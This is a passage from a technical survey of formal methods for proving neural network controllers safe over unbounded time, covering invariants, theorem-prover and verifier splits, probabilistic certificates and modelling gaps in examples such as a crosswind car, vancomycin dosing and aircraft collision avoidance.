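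The cart-pole share of 5.4 per cent is better than it looks, because a set half as wide as the box in each of its four dimensions would fill only 6.25 per cent of it. A linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller designed for the linear approximation of the system, gave an invariant set that filled 0.19 per cent of the box.

On the three largest systems, dReal timed out on the decrease condition, and α,β-CROWN stopped with invalid numbers or an internal error. The α,β-CROWN failures may come from software faults on this type of query, so they don't show that its bounds are too weak. Li and colleagues report successful α,β-CROWN proofs for a planar drone, using different certificates.

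In the last two rows, the proof time increased more than 60-fold from six variables to eight. If each further pair of variables increased it by the same factor, a proof for twelve variables would take more than two years on the same card. The systems differ in other ways, so this is only a rough guide, but Wei and colleagues also describe high-dimensional systems as a fundamental challenge for branch and bound. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) suggests the same difficulty. Its interval check for a drone examined 21 million cells, but the verified set's share of the box rounds to zero.

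Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the difficulty of verification rather than remove it. In these experiments, the difficulty comes from the number of state variables instead of the number of steps. A cart-pole proof that holds for all time takes seconds, but a twelve-variable drone still cannot be verified, even though its certificate concerns only one step.

To avoid verifying a certificate over an entire high-dimensional state space, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes a monitor that, at each time step, over-approximates the states reachable within a short lookahead and verifies the certificate only on that region. This requires much less computation than checking the whole space. The monitor can give early warning, but its guarantee at any moment covers only the lookahead, not all time.

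### Was the 2021 method the first?

Bacci and colleagues claim that their time-unbounded method was the first, but their paper does not cite three earlier works that are relevant to that claim.

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), by Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, is the closest. They looked for barrier functions for systems with neural controllers. A linear program fitted a candidate function to simulated runs, and a solver then checked the barrier conditions for all states. They tested this on a model of a car steered along a path by a neural network. Barrier functions have no time limit, so this method could already prove a neural controller safe for all time. The 2021 claim is therefore too broad as worded.

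Early neural Lyapunov control is a less certain precedent for the 2021 claim. It counts only where the controller was itself a neural network, and a neural Lyapunov function can also certify a simple linear controller. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues (2019) with popularising the idea of learning a Lyapunov function and a controller together. Their Lyapunov function was a neural network, and a solver searched for counterexamples until it could verify a region of attraction. A system that starts in that region stays safe for all time if the unsafe states lie outside it.

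Zhu and colleagues proved safety for a short program that imitates a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, not for the network itself, because they found existing network verifiers ineffective over an infinite horizon. A random search fits the program to the network's actions, and a constraint solver looks for a polynomial barrier function for the program. If the solver fails, counterexamples guide the next attempt. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the program was a single line, −12.05η − 5.87ω. It keeps the pendulum within 90 degrees of upright if it starts within 20 degrees of upright with an angular velocity of at most 20 degrees per second.

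The program and its invariant then act as a shield. At every step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it uses the program's action, which the barrier proof guarantees will keep the system inside the invariant. If the model is accurate, the combined system is safe for all time, even if the network alone would fail. The shield typically added a few per cent to the running time across the experiments. It never intervened in the pendulum simulations, but this does not prove that the network is safe without the shield.

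Bacci and colleagues' contribution was to compute an invariant for the trained network itself, without a substitute program or a separately fitted certificate. They also make the narrower claim that no available method based on abstract interpretation (the family of set-propagation techniques) had produced a set that was both safe and invariant on reinforcement-learning problems. None of the three earlier works contradicts this narrower claim.

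## Splitting the proof between a theorem prover and a network verifier

Certificate proofs get harder as the number of state variables grows, because each query includes the environment. The alternative is to keep the environment out of the verifier. A person finds a property ψ of the network alone, chosen so that any controller with ψ keeps the whole system safe. The proof then has two parts:

- For every controller f, if f has ψ, then the closed loop with f is safe for all time.
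- The trained network N has ψ.

The first part is ordinary mathematics about the environment and does not mention N. A person proves it in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of the proof. The second part is step-wise verification, the kind of query that network verifiers handle best.

In the running example, ψ could be "if |x| ≤ 1, then |x + 0.5u| ≤ 0.8". The next state then has absolute value at most 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so |x| ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant for every policy that satisfies ψ. The policy u = −x satisfies ψ because |x + 0.5u| is at most 0.5. If a developer retrains the policy, they only need to check again that it satisfies ψ.

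### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues apply this method to a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore posed in 1990. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. The state consists of the car's position p across the road, its sideways velocity v, the wind speed w and the latest sensor reading s. One step changes them as follows:

- w' = w + Δ, where the wind shift Δ is at most 1 in size;
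- p' = p + v + w';
- s' = p' + e', where the sensor error e' is at most 0.25 in size;
- v' = v + c(s', s), where c is the neural network.

The car is on the road if |p| ≤ 3. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), the earlier paper that introduced the example, sets all four variables to 0 at the start and puts no limit on the wind speed or the car's velocity.

The property ψ is that whenever |s'| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25,

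|c(s', s) + 2s' − s| < 1.25.

The term 2s' − s is roughly the car's next position if it moves as far as it did in the last step. The network therefore has to cancel that term to within 1.25.

To see why this is enough, consider the position one step later. It is p'' = p' + v' + w'', and v' + w'' equals v + w' + c(s', s) + Δ', where Δ' is the new wind shift. The position update gives v + w' = p' − p, so

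p'' = 2p' − p + c(s', s) + Δ'.

Each position is a reading minus its error, so p' = s' − e' and p = s − e. Substituting these gives

p'' = [c(s', s) + 2s' − s] − 2e' + e + Δ'.

The bracket is below 1.25 in absolute value, and the other terms are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1, so the total is below 3, the edge of the road.

If two consecutive positions are on the road, both readings are within 3.25 and ψ applies. The car starts at 0 and the first wind shift moves it by at most 1, so its first two positions are on the road. The third is therefore on the road too, and repeating the argument shows the same for every later position.

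The proof can be written as an inductive invariant with three conditions: |p| ≤ 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| ≤ 2. The wind and the velocity can each grow without bound, but they must nearly cancel. A tool that bounded them separately would never find a closed set, for the same reason octagons failed on the cruise-control problem.

The original controller was a short formula instead of a network, and its model had whole-number positions and no sensor error. The documentation of Imandra, an industrial theorem prover, includes a proof for this version. The proof uses a list of 13 "good" combinations of p and v + w. In all 13, p + v + w lies between −2 and 2, so the neural proof relies on the same condition as the original.

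### One specification, two tools

The two parts of the proof need the same ψ in two formats. Daggitt and colleagues built Vehicle, a language in which a developer writes ψ once. Vehicle turns ψ into queries for the verifier Marabou and a file for the theorem prover. It can also turn ψ into a training loss, which is useful because networks often fail to learn such a property from data alone.

The translation is less trivial than it sounds, since the network does not take metres as input. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, describe a version that rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, by (s + 4)/8. They call the difficulty of connecting a proof in metres to a proof about such rescaled numbers the "embedding gap". With x₀ and x₁ for the rescaled new and old readings and y for the output, ψ becomes

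2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25, for x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

*Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) gives the two resulting queries. In one, the verifier searches for an input with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75, and in the other, for an input with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25. If neither input exists, the network satisfies ψ.

The network in the 2022 paper has three layers and over 20,000 nodes, while recent proofs in the theorem prover Coq (now called Rocq) had handled networks of 10 or 20 nodes. This scale is possible because the theorem prover never loads the network. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* shows that the exported file declares the controller as a function with unknown contents and adds ψ as a fact about it. The task does not need a network this large, since the linear formula c = s − 2s' satisfies ψ exactly, and Daggitt and colleagues call their network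 "complete overkill".

By 2026 they had proved the car safe for all time in four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The provers differ in how much mathematics they provide. Agda's standard library has no standard representation of the real numbers, so the export to Agda uses fractions, which is sound for ReLU networks but not for networks with functions such as tanh. Imandra has real numbers but no library for exponentials, logarithms or derivatives. The car's model needs none of these because the car moves in discrete steps.

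### Drug doses in continuous time

A second case study does need them. *Vancomycert* concerns a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its blood concentration gets too high. The network takes the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs the next dose. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs.

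After a dose D, the concentration rises while the body absorbs the drug and then falls as the body eliminates it:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates of absorption and elimination and V is the volume of blood. The peak comes at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). The total concentration is the sum over all doses so far.

The safety claim is that this total never exceeds a limit, however many doses are given. The property ψ is that the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose stays within the limit. Suppose the total is within the limit when a dose is due. If the interval between doses is at least the time to the peak, every earlier dose is past its peak, so the concentration from those doses can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so by ψ the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the argument repeats.

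The concentration curve is nonlinear in time, but its peak is proportional to the dose, so ψ is linear in the network's output and Marabou can check it. For example, Daggitt and colleagues give a file that sets kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a concentration limit of 30. With these values, each unit of drug raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415. At a concentration of 20, ψ allows a dose of up to about 240.

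The Rocq proof covers all positive values of the patient's parameters, as long as kₐ and kₑ differ. Marabou checks only one set of parameters at a time, so each patient needs a new run. The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines, and Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first in a general-purpose theorem prover to show that a neural controller in continuous time is safe for all time.

The guarantee has several medical gaps. As printed, the total includes only the doses that the controller has given. Drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is missing from the later totals, so strictly the theorem covers only patients who start with no drug in their blood. The argument would probably extend to other patients if the model included the earlier drug and that drug was past its peak.

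The check also assumes one blood volume for all weights between 50 and 100 kilograms, because a volume that varied with weight would make ψ nonlinear. It covers only temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre. The proof does not show that patients stay in those ranges, and a patient who recovers may well leave them.

The network learned to imitate a rule-based dosing scheme on 50 simulated patients, and its developers did not evaluate how well it treats them. They suggest a network trained by reinforcement learning as a more relevant next case. The same method would apply, because ψ concerns only what the network computes, however it was trained.

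### Deriving ψ from a control envelope

In both examples a person worked out ψ by hand. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives ψ automatically from an existing safety proof. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix computer decisions with differential equations. Researchers have used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, to prove control envelopes safe for all time. An envelope lists the actions allowed in each state and leaves the choice among them open.

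Cruise control is their introductory example, and a simplified version shows the idea. Let p be the gap to the car in front, v the speed at which it is closing, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between two decisions. The invariant is that braking can still prevent a crash, which requires a gap of more than v²/(2B). Braking is always allowed. An acceleration a is allowed if the gap will still be long enough after T seconds:

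p − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B).

With B = 5 metres per second squared, T = 1 second and v = 10 metres per second, the action a = 2 gives a closing speed of 12 metres per second after one second, so the remaining gap must be more than 14.4 metres. The action is therefore allowed from a gap of 30 metres, which shrinks to 19, but not from a gap of 20 metres, which shrinks to 9.

The property ψ is then "if the state is in the invariant, the network's action is allowed". Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier finds no counterexample to ψ, the system is safe for all time when the network replaces the envelope. An existing tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into the required formula.

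This ψ contains squares and many combinations of "and" and "or", which most network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure called Mosaic that works around the limitation:

- It encloses each curved boundary between straight-edged approximations. For example, for closing speeds up to 100, the requirement p ≥ v²/(2B) certainly holds if p ≥ 50²/(2B) at speeds up to 50 and p ≥ 100²/(2B) above that.
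- It divides the inputs into regions that do not overlap and writes one linear query for each.
- The verifier nnenum finds every part of a region in which the network violates the approximate property. Within each such part the network is a single linear function.
- An exact solver checks whether a violation of the true, curved property exists there, and discards the part if not.

The result is sound and complete for ReLU networks. On the cruise-control problem, the procedure either proved ψ or found all the counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation.

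### Airborne collision avoidance

The main test used networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. An earlier proof in differential dynamic logic supplied the envelope. Teuber and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft flies level, and considered height differences of up to 8,000 feet and potential collisions 6 to 40 seconds away. They left out the advisory "clear of conflict". In the table, climb and descent rates are minimums in feet per minute.

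| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Regions with violations | First violation found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | none | – |
| Descend, 1,500 | unsafe | 5.5 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb, 1,500 | unsafe | 5.2 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 | unsafe | 4.1 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 | unsafe | 4.9 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
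| Strengthen descent, 2,500 | unsafe | 3.7 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb, 2,500 | unsafe | 4.5 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

The method proved two of the eight networks safe and the other six unsafe. In one violation, the network's advice to the pilot switches from climbing to descending, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. Even the two safe networks failed once the other aircraft could climb or descend.

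Mosaic made these proofs practical because it needed only about 19,000 queries, whereas a direct rewriting of ψ could have produced up to 39 trillion. Without the exact check at the end, the approximation would have left spurious counterexamples for the "do not climb" network.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, where the problem would have appeared only under unlikely gusts. This is a strong reason to check ψ even when test results look good.

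*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) later applied the logic to a highway-driving case study with a neural controller. It proved that no collisions occur in its model over an infinite time horizon, even when reaction times vary. The work also found inconsistencies between the case study's written specification and its simulator, which a network trained in that simulator would have inherited.

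### The price of the split

Someone has to find ψ and prove that it is sufficient. Daggitt and colleagues expect this to take deep expertise in the problem domain. The crosswind proof is a few lines of algebra once ψ is known, but it is not obvious from the dynamics that 2s' − s is the right quantity to consider. An envelope saves this work only where someone has already proved one. Some systems may also have no sufficient ψ that is simple enough for a verifier.

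A network can fail ψ and still be safe. Suppose the car's controller computes s − 2s' when both readings are within 2 and outputs a useless value otherwise. The bracket in the formula for p'' is then 0, so the car stays within 1.75 of the centre, its readings stay within 2, and it never leaves the road. But ψ covers readings up to 3.25, so the verifier rejects this controller. Showing that a network is dangerous therefore requires an actual run, like the near-collision above.

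The tools can make ψ even stricter. Marabou does not handle strict inequalities, so the drug-dosing study had to require a total strictly below the limit, not equal to it. No dose can satisfy that when the concentration is at the limit, so the developers split ψ in two. Above 99 per cent of the limit, the network must output less than 0.001, which they treat as no dose. In the example with a limit of 30, a dose of 7 at a concentration of 29.7 would be safe, but this ψ forbids it.

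The guarantee also holds only within the ranges that the verifier checked. Teuber and colleagues let the user restrict the proof to the values on which the network was trained, by adding a test to the model that discards any run that leaves them. The theorem remains true but doesn't cover the discarded runs, so someone has to show separately that the real system stays within the ranges.

ψ must also have the same meaning in both tools. Daggitt and colleagues argue that the risk of a mismatch is low because Vehicle's language is small. However, the Rocq file for the car in their appendix gives the rescaling as s + 4/8, which under the usual order of operations is s + 0.5, while the Agda file and Marabou's queries have (s + 4)/8. If the printed file is accurate, the assumption in Rocq is mostly about the network's behaviour at inputs that Marabou never checked. Rocq could not detect this because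 it has no access to the network's weights.

Units are a similar problem, because neither tool checks them. *Vancomycert* gives concentrations in millimoles per litre. In that unit, a limit of 30 would allow about 43 grams of vancomycin per litre of blood, so the intended unit is presumably milligrams per litre.

The theorem prover accepts the verifier's answer without checking it, so it would not catch a bug in Marabou or Vehicle. Daggitt and colleagues hope to have verifiers produce proofs that the theorem prover can check. Someone could also retrain the network and forget to verify it again. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle guards against this by storing a fingerprint of the network file and comparing it with the current file when the prover checks the proof. The Isabelle and Imandra versions do not yet have this safeguard.

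## Random environments and imperfect models

The all-time proofs so far assume that the disturbance stays within a known set and that the model of the environment is exact. Real noise often has no strict limit, and real environments differ from their models. Both problems get worse as the run gets longer.

### Small risks over a long run

If a system fails with probability p at every step, whatever happened before, it survives T steps with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is one in a million, the chance of surviving a million steps is about 37 per cent. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in less than 28 hours. For it to survive a year with probability 99 per cent, p would have to be about 3 in 100 billion.

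Over unlimited time, any constant risk of failure per step makes failure certain. A system has a positive chance of lasting forever only if the risk shrinks fast enough for its sum over all steps to be finite. For example, if the risk starts at 0.001 and halves at every step, the sum is 0.002, and the system lasts forever with probability at least 99.8 per cent.

With Gaussian noise, the risk never shrinks in this way. Suppose the disturbance in the running example, x' = 0.5x + w, is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. From x = 0, the next state is bad if |w| is at least 2 (four standard deviations), which happens about 63 times in a million. From every other safe state the chance is higher, because 0.5x is closer to one edge. So the system survives 100,000 steps with probability at most 0.2 per cent, and eventually leaves the safe region with probability one. The same argument works for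 any bounded region and any amount of Gaussian noise.

A system that is certain to fail eventually can still run safely for a very long time. If the standard deviation is 0.2 and the system starts with |x| ≤ 0.4, the chance of a bad state at any given step is below 10⁻¹⁷. At ten steps a second, the chance of entering a bad state within a century is less than one in a million. The system is not safe over unbounded time, but a time-bounded claim could cover any realistic period of use.

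### When lasting forever is possible

The Gaussian example is a case of a general theorem. An absorbing set is a set of states that the system, once inside, has probability one of never leaving. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states that if the safe region is closed and bounded, the chance of staying in it forever is zero from every state exactly when the region contains no absorbing set. With Gaussian noise at every step, no bounded set is absorbing.

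Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a sharper result for random disturbances that stay within a bounded set W and can fall near any point of it. The system then has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which the system cannot leave under any disturbance in W. Accepting a small failure probability therefore allows more starting states, but it does not make an all-time claim possible where no robust invariant set exists.

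Consider x' = x² + w, where w is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1, and the bad states are those with x ≥ 2. The interval |x| ≤ 0.88 is invariant, since 0.88² + 0.1 is about 0.874. From 0.95, just outside the interval, the next state falls inside with probability 39 per cent, and the system is then safe forever. But if the disturbance is +0.1 at every step, the state goes to 1.00, 1.11, 1.32, 1.85 and 3.50. The probability of staying safe forever from 0.95 is therefore at least 39 per cent but less than 100.

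Wu and colleagues turn this into a method that first computes a robust invariant set, which requires only the dynamics and W. They then use recorded disturbances to certify starting states from which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system reaches that set within a fixed time without first becoming unsafe. The recorded sample might be unrepresentative, so the guarantee holds only with confidence 1 − δ. They demonstrate the method on polynomial systems. A ReLU policy is not polynomial, so verifying one would require a different way to search for the invariant set.

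*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) had earlier claimed a stronger result, that two kinds of barrier function guarantee safety with probability one under Gaussian noise. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed with a small example that one of the two theorems is false. It also gave a new proof of the other theorem and used it to repair the false one. These results concern continuous time, where noise acts in tiny increments and a controller can push back harder as the state nears the edge of the safe set. The 2023 paper discusses how much the guarantee depends on controls without an upper limit, which no real motor can provide. In discrete time, even unlimited force would not secure the guarantee, because a single large disturbance can carry the state across the edge before the controller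 acts again.

### Counting probabilities in a finite model

A verifier can bound the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps by replacing the closed loop with a finite model. Bacci and Parker (2020) do this in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* for policies whose actions sometimes go wrong. In their experiments, every action has a 20 per cent chance of being "sticky", meaning the system executes it twice.

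Their tool, MOSAIC, starts with a box of starting states and uses branch and bound to split it into smaller boxes on which the network always chooses the same action. For each smaller box, it computes one box of successors if the action works normally and another if the action sticks, and labels them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Repeating this for k steps gives a Markov decision process, a finite graph with both choices and random transitions. The choices represent uncertainty about where in a box the state lies. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then finds the choices that make failure most likely, which gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure. If the bound is too high, MOSAIC splits the starting boxes further and repeats the analysis.

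The graph grows quickly. With a horizon of seven steps, a pendulum task produced about 160,000 abstract states, and 225,000 after refinement. Cart-pole produced about 75,000. The pendulum run took 50 minutes and the cart-pole run took 30, for networks with three layers of 64 neurons.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that the network computes. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach to these policies. An action's probability may vary within a box, so each arrow in the graph carries an interval of probabilities. Softmax, which converts the network's raw scores into probabilities, is not linear, so a MILP bounds the scores first and the tool then converts these bounds into bounds on the probabilities. The printed conversion formula is wrong. For two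 actions with scores 0 and −5, it gives an upper bound of 0.0025 on a probability that is 0.993. This is presumably a misprint, since the upper bound on one action's probability should use the lower bounds on the other actions' scores.

| Task | Steps | Lowest bound on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small starting region | 20 | 0 | 1 min |
| Bouncing ball, large starting region | 20 | 0 | 33 min |
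| Cruise control | 7 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69 min |

These were typically the longest horizons that the tool could handle within three hours. The cruise-control row shows that safety within such a horizon reveals little about safety in the next few steps. The starting region includes a state in which the rear car is 3 metres behind the front car and travelling 4 metres per second faster. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, the rear car needs 8 metres to match speeds, so it will crash whatever the policy does. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the earlier version of the task, a car that always brakes is still safe at step 7 but crashes at step 9.

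Finer boxes do not remove the time limit. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, point out that the error bounds for such abstractions grow linearly with the number of steps and become useless over an infinite horizon. They instead find the absorbing sets first and reduce the rest to a finite-horizon problem. Wu and colleagues' method has the same structure.

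If the environment is finite, the abstraction is unnecessary and the horizon can be infinite. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) start from an exact finite model of the environment, run the trained policy on every state it can reach, and record the probability of each action. This produces a Markov chain, which they analyse with the model checker Storm. The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size hardly matters. However, the policy must have no memory, and the states and actions must be discrete.

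One of their tests is a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber. If the policy always takes its most probable action, it reaches 8,192 states and never collides with a falling object. If the same network samples its actions, as it did in training, it reaches 40,960 states and eventually collides with probability one. Over time, occasional improbable actions make failure certain, as the Gaussian noise does in the running example.

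### Certificates that hold on average

For continuous states, barrier functions have a probabilistic counterpart. A supermartingale certificate B gives every state a number of at least 0, and its expected value does not rise in one step:

E[B(x')] ≤ B(x).

B may increase in a single step, as long as it does not increase on average. If B is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/δ at every bad state, then by Ville's inequality the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most δ. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the inequality in this form.

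To prove the bound, we follow B along a run and freeze its value as soon as it reaches 1/δ. After n steps, the expected frozen value is still at most 1. If the chance that B had reached 1/δ by then were greater than δ, the expected value would be greater than δ × 1/δ = 1, which is impossible. Since this holds for every n, the bound covers all time.

The bound can be useful when the noise is Gaussian. If the running example has, instead of the disturbance, a faulty actuator that multiplies every action by 1 + e, where e is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.4, the closed loop becomes x' = (0.5 − 0.5e)x. The expected value of x'² is then 0.29x², so the function B(x) = x²/0.16 is a supermartingale. It is at most 1 if |x| ≤ 0.4 and at least 25 in the bad states, so the chance of ever reaching a bad state from |x| ≤ 0.4 is at most 4 per cent. Using the fourth power instead of the square reduces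 this bound to 0.16 per cent.

The bound can be below one because the noise vanishes at x = 0, which makes {0} an absorbing set. With additive Gaussian noise, there is no such set and failure is certain, so no valid certificate can give a bound below one. For example, x² fails as a certificate because at x = 0 its expected value rises from 0 to the variance of the noise.

For a fixed horizon, the expected value of B can be allowed to rise by up to a constant c per step. The probability of reaching a bad state within T steps is then at most (B(x(0)) + cT) divided by the lowest value of B in the bad states. This bound depends heavily on the choice of B. For noise with standard deviation 0.2, the function x² has c = 0.04 and gives the bound 0.04 + 0.01T, which is uninformative from step 96 onwards, when it reaches 1. The function exp(6.25x²) has a larger c, about 0.41, but exceeds 72 billion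 in the bad states, so its bound stays below 0.2 per cent for a year at ten steps a second.

Tasks that end avoid the problem of accumulating risk. In a reach-avoid task, the system must reach a target before it enters a bad state, and nothing after it reaches the target counts. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) trains neural networks as certificates for such tasks. The certificate's expected value must fall by a fixed amount at every step outside the target, so the system cannot wander forever. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves that, with probability one, the certificate's value along a run (with suitable stopping rules) settles either at 0, which means success, or above the level that marks the bad states. Ville's inequality limits the chance of the second outcome.

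Checking such a certificate is harder than checking a barrier function, because the verifier has to bound an average over all disturbances. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) divides the state space into small cells and uses a limit on the network's steepness to cover the states between the points it checks. This is more difficult when the certificate is steep. For a failure probability of one in a million, the certificate has to rise from 1 to 1,000,000, while its logarithm only has to rise from 0 to about 14.

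*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that discrete-time methods of this kind have mostly been limited to low-dimensional systems because they partition the states, and sometimes the noise too. Its own method works in continuous time and scales to at least ten dimensions. In exchange, the certificate is correct only with a chosen level of confidence.

Reinforcement learning may already produce a suitable function, because many algorithms estimate a policy's value function V, the expected sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that, with the right reward, 1/(1 − γ) − V is a certificate for any policy that meets its specification with probability one. One version of the theorem also requires the policy to reach the rewarded states within a bounded expected time. For example,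 if the agent receives a reward of 1 in every state of the set it must reach, V rises on average as the agent gets closer. They confirmed the result on finite grid worlds, where they could compute V exactly.

Two obstacles remain for continuous tasks. The theorem assumes a known set of states that the system never leaves, and finding that set is the hard part of an all-time safety proof. V must also be very accurate, because the guaranteed fall per step is only (1 − γ)γ^(H−1), where H bounds the expected number of steps to the goal. With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, this is about 0.0000004 on a scale that runs to 100, and a network trained on samples will usually have larger errors.

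### Policies with random weights

Training a Bayesian neural network produces a mean and a standard deviation σ for each weight, and the network draws new random weights whenever it runs. The spread of the outputs indicates how uncertain the network is. With Gaussian weights, though, any output may occur, including an unsafe one. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore call such policies unsafe by default. They also consider a high probability of safety insufficient, because even 99.9 per cent leaves a thousand expected failures in a fleet of a million vehicles.

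They look for the widest range around the mean weights, with the same width for every weight, for which the system is safe whichever values the network draws. The policy then discards any draw outside this range. The proof of safety is an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave. A second, ordinary neural network represents the set by being positive inside it and negative outside. A MILP searches for a state in the set and a choice of weights that together lead out of it, and they train the second network on any counterexample it finds. The random weights add little to the MILP because, if a neuron's output h is not negative and its weight lies between m − ε and m + ε, their product lies between (m − ε)h and (m + ε)h, which are both linear in h.

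| Task | Random weights from the second layer on | Random weights in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2σ, 760 s | 0.5σ, 96 s |
| Pendulum | 2σ, 40 s | 1.5σ, 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2σ, 154 s | 1.5σ, 225 s |

The table gives the widest range that Lechner and colleagues could prove safe, with the running time of their most effective variant. A range of 2σ keeps 95 per cent of the draws for each weight, so the policy behaves much as before. A range of 0.5σ keeps only 38 per cent and reduces the spread of each weight to less than a third of its original value, which removes most of the randomness that made the network Bayesian. The printed algorithm returns "unsafe" when it runs out of time, but that only means it found no invariant. The tests used deterministic environments, and Lechner and colleagues leave random ones to future work.

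### What the model leaves out

Even a proof that uses no probabilities applies only to a model, which may not match reality. Marzari and colleagues list this mismatch among the field's open problems, and ask whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to one closed loop or to a set of possible environments. In the running example, the effects of several kinds of error are easy to calculate.

A discrete-time proof covers only the moments at which the policy acts. A weight that completes exactly one swing per control step would be in the same position at every moment the proof covers, so it would appear motionless. Whether some of the competition's specifications held also depended on the choice between discrete and continuous time. One remedy is to add a safety margin based on speed. Between two control steps τ seconds apart, a state that changes at a rate of at most v stays within vτ/2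 of the nearer of the two states that the proof covers. For a cart that moves at up to 2 metres per second and a step of 0.1 seconds, a margin of 10 centimetres is enough.

Rounding errors are tiny in one step but may accumulate. In the best-known case, which did not involve a neural network, a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an incoming missile in 1991, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office found that the system counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with a slightly inaccurate value for 0.1. After 100 hours of continuous operation, its clock was off by about a third of a second. A test of a few hours would have shown a much smaller error.

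The clock drifted because nothing in the system reduced earlier errors. A closed loop that pulls its state back does reduce them, so it tolerates more error. If each step of the running example adds a rounding error of up to η, the interval |x| ≤ 1 remains invariant as long as 0.5 + 0.2 + η ≤ 1, which allows errors of up to 0.3. The interval |x| ≤ 0.4 is also invariant in exact arithmetic, but it tolerates no rounding error. The verifier's own calculations must account for rounding too, and its conclusions remain sound if it rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down.

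Sensor errors reduce the same margin. If the policy receives x + d instead of x, with |d| at most D, the next state shifts by up to 0.5D, and the interval |x| ≤ 1 stays closed for D up to 0.6. A larger interval allows a larger error, but no safe interval remains once D reaches 1.6. The same effect probably contributed to the drop in proved cruise-control policies from 20 to 5 when the sensors were noisy.

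Controllers that rely on cameras are harder to verify, because nobody has a formula for the image that a given state produces. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) study an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second while a network estimates its position and heading from the images of a camera on the wing. They leave the image out of the model and treat the estimate as the true state plus a bounded error. They compute the states from which the worst possible errors could lead to failure within a fixed time. The guarantee holds only while the errors stay within the bound. Lin and colleagues argue that assuming a bound loses no generality, since one can always choose one large enough for every error that will occur in use, but nobody knows in advance how large it must be. An unfamiliar runway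 or low sun could produce an error larger than any in the test data.

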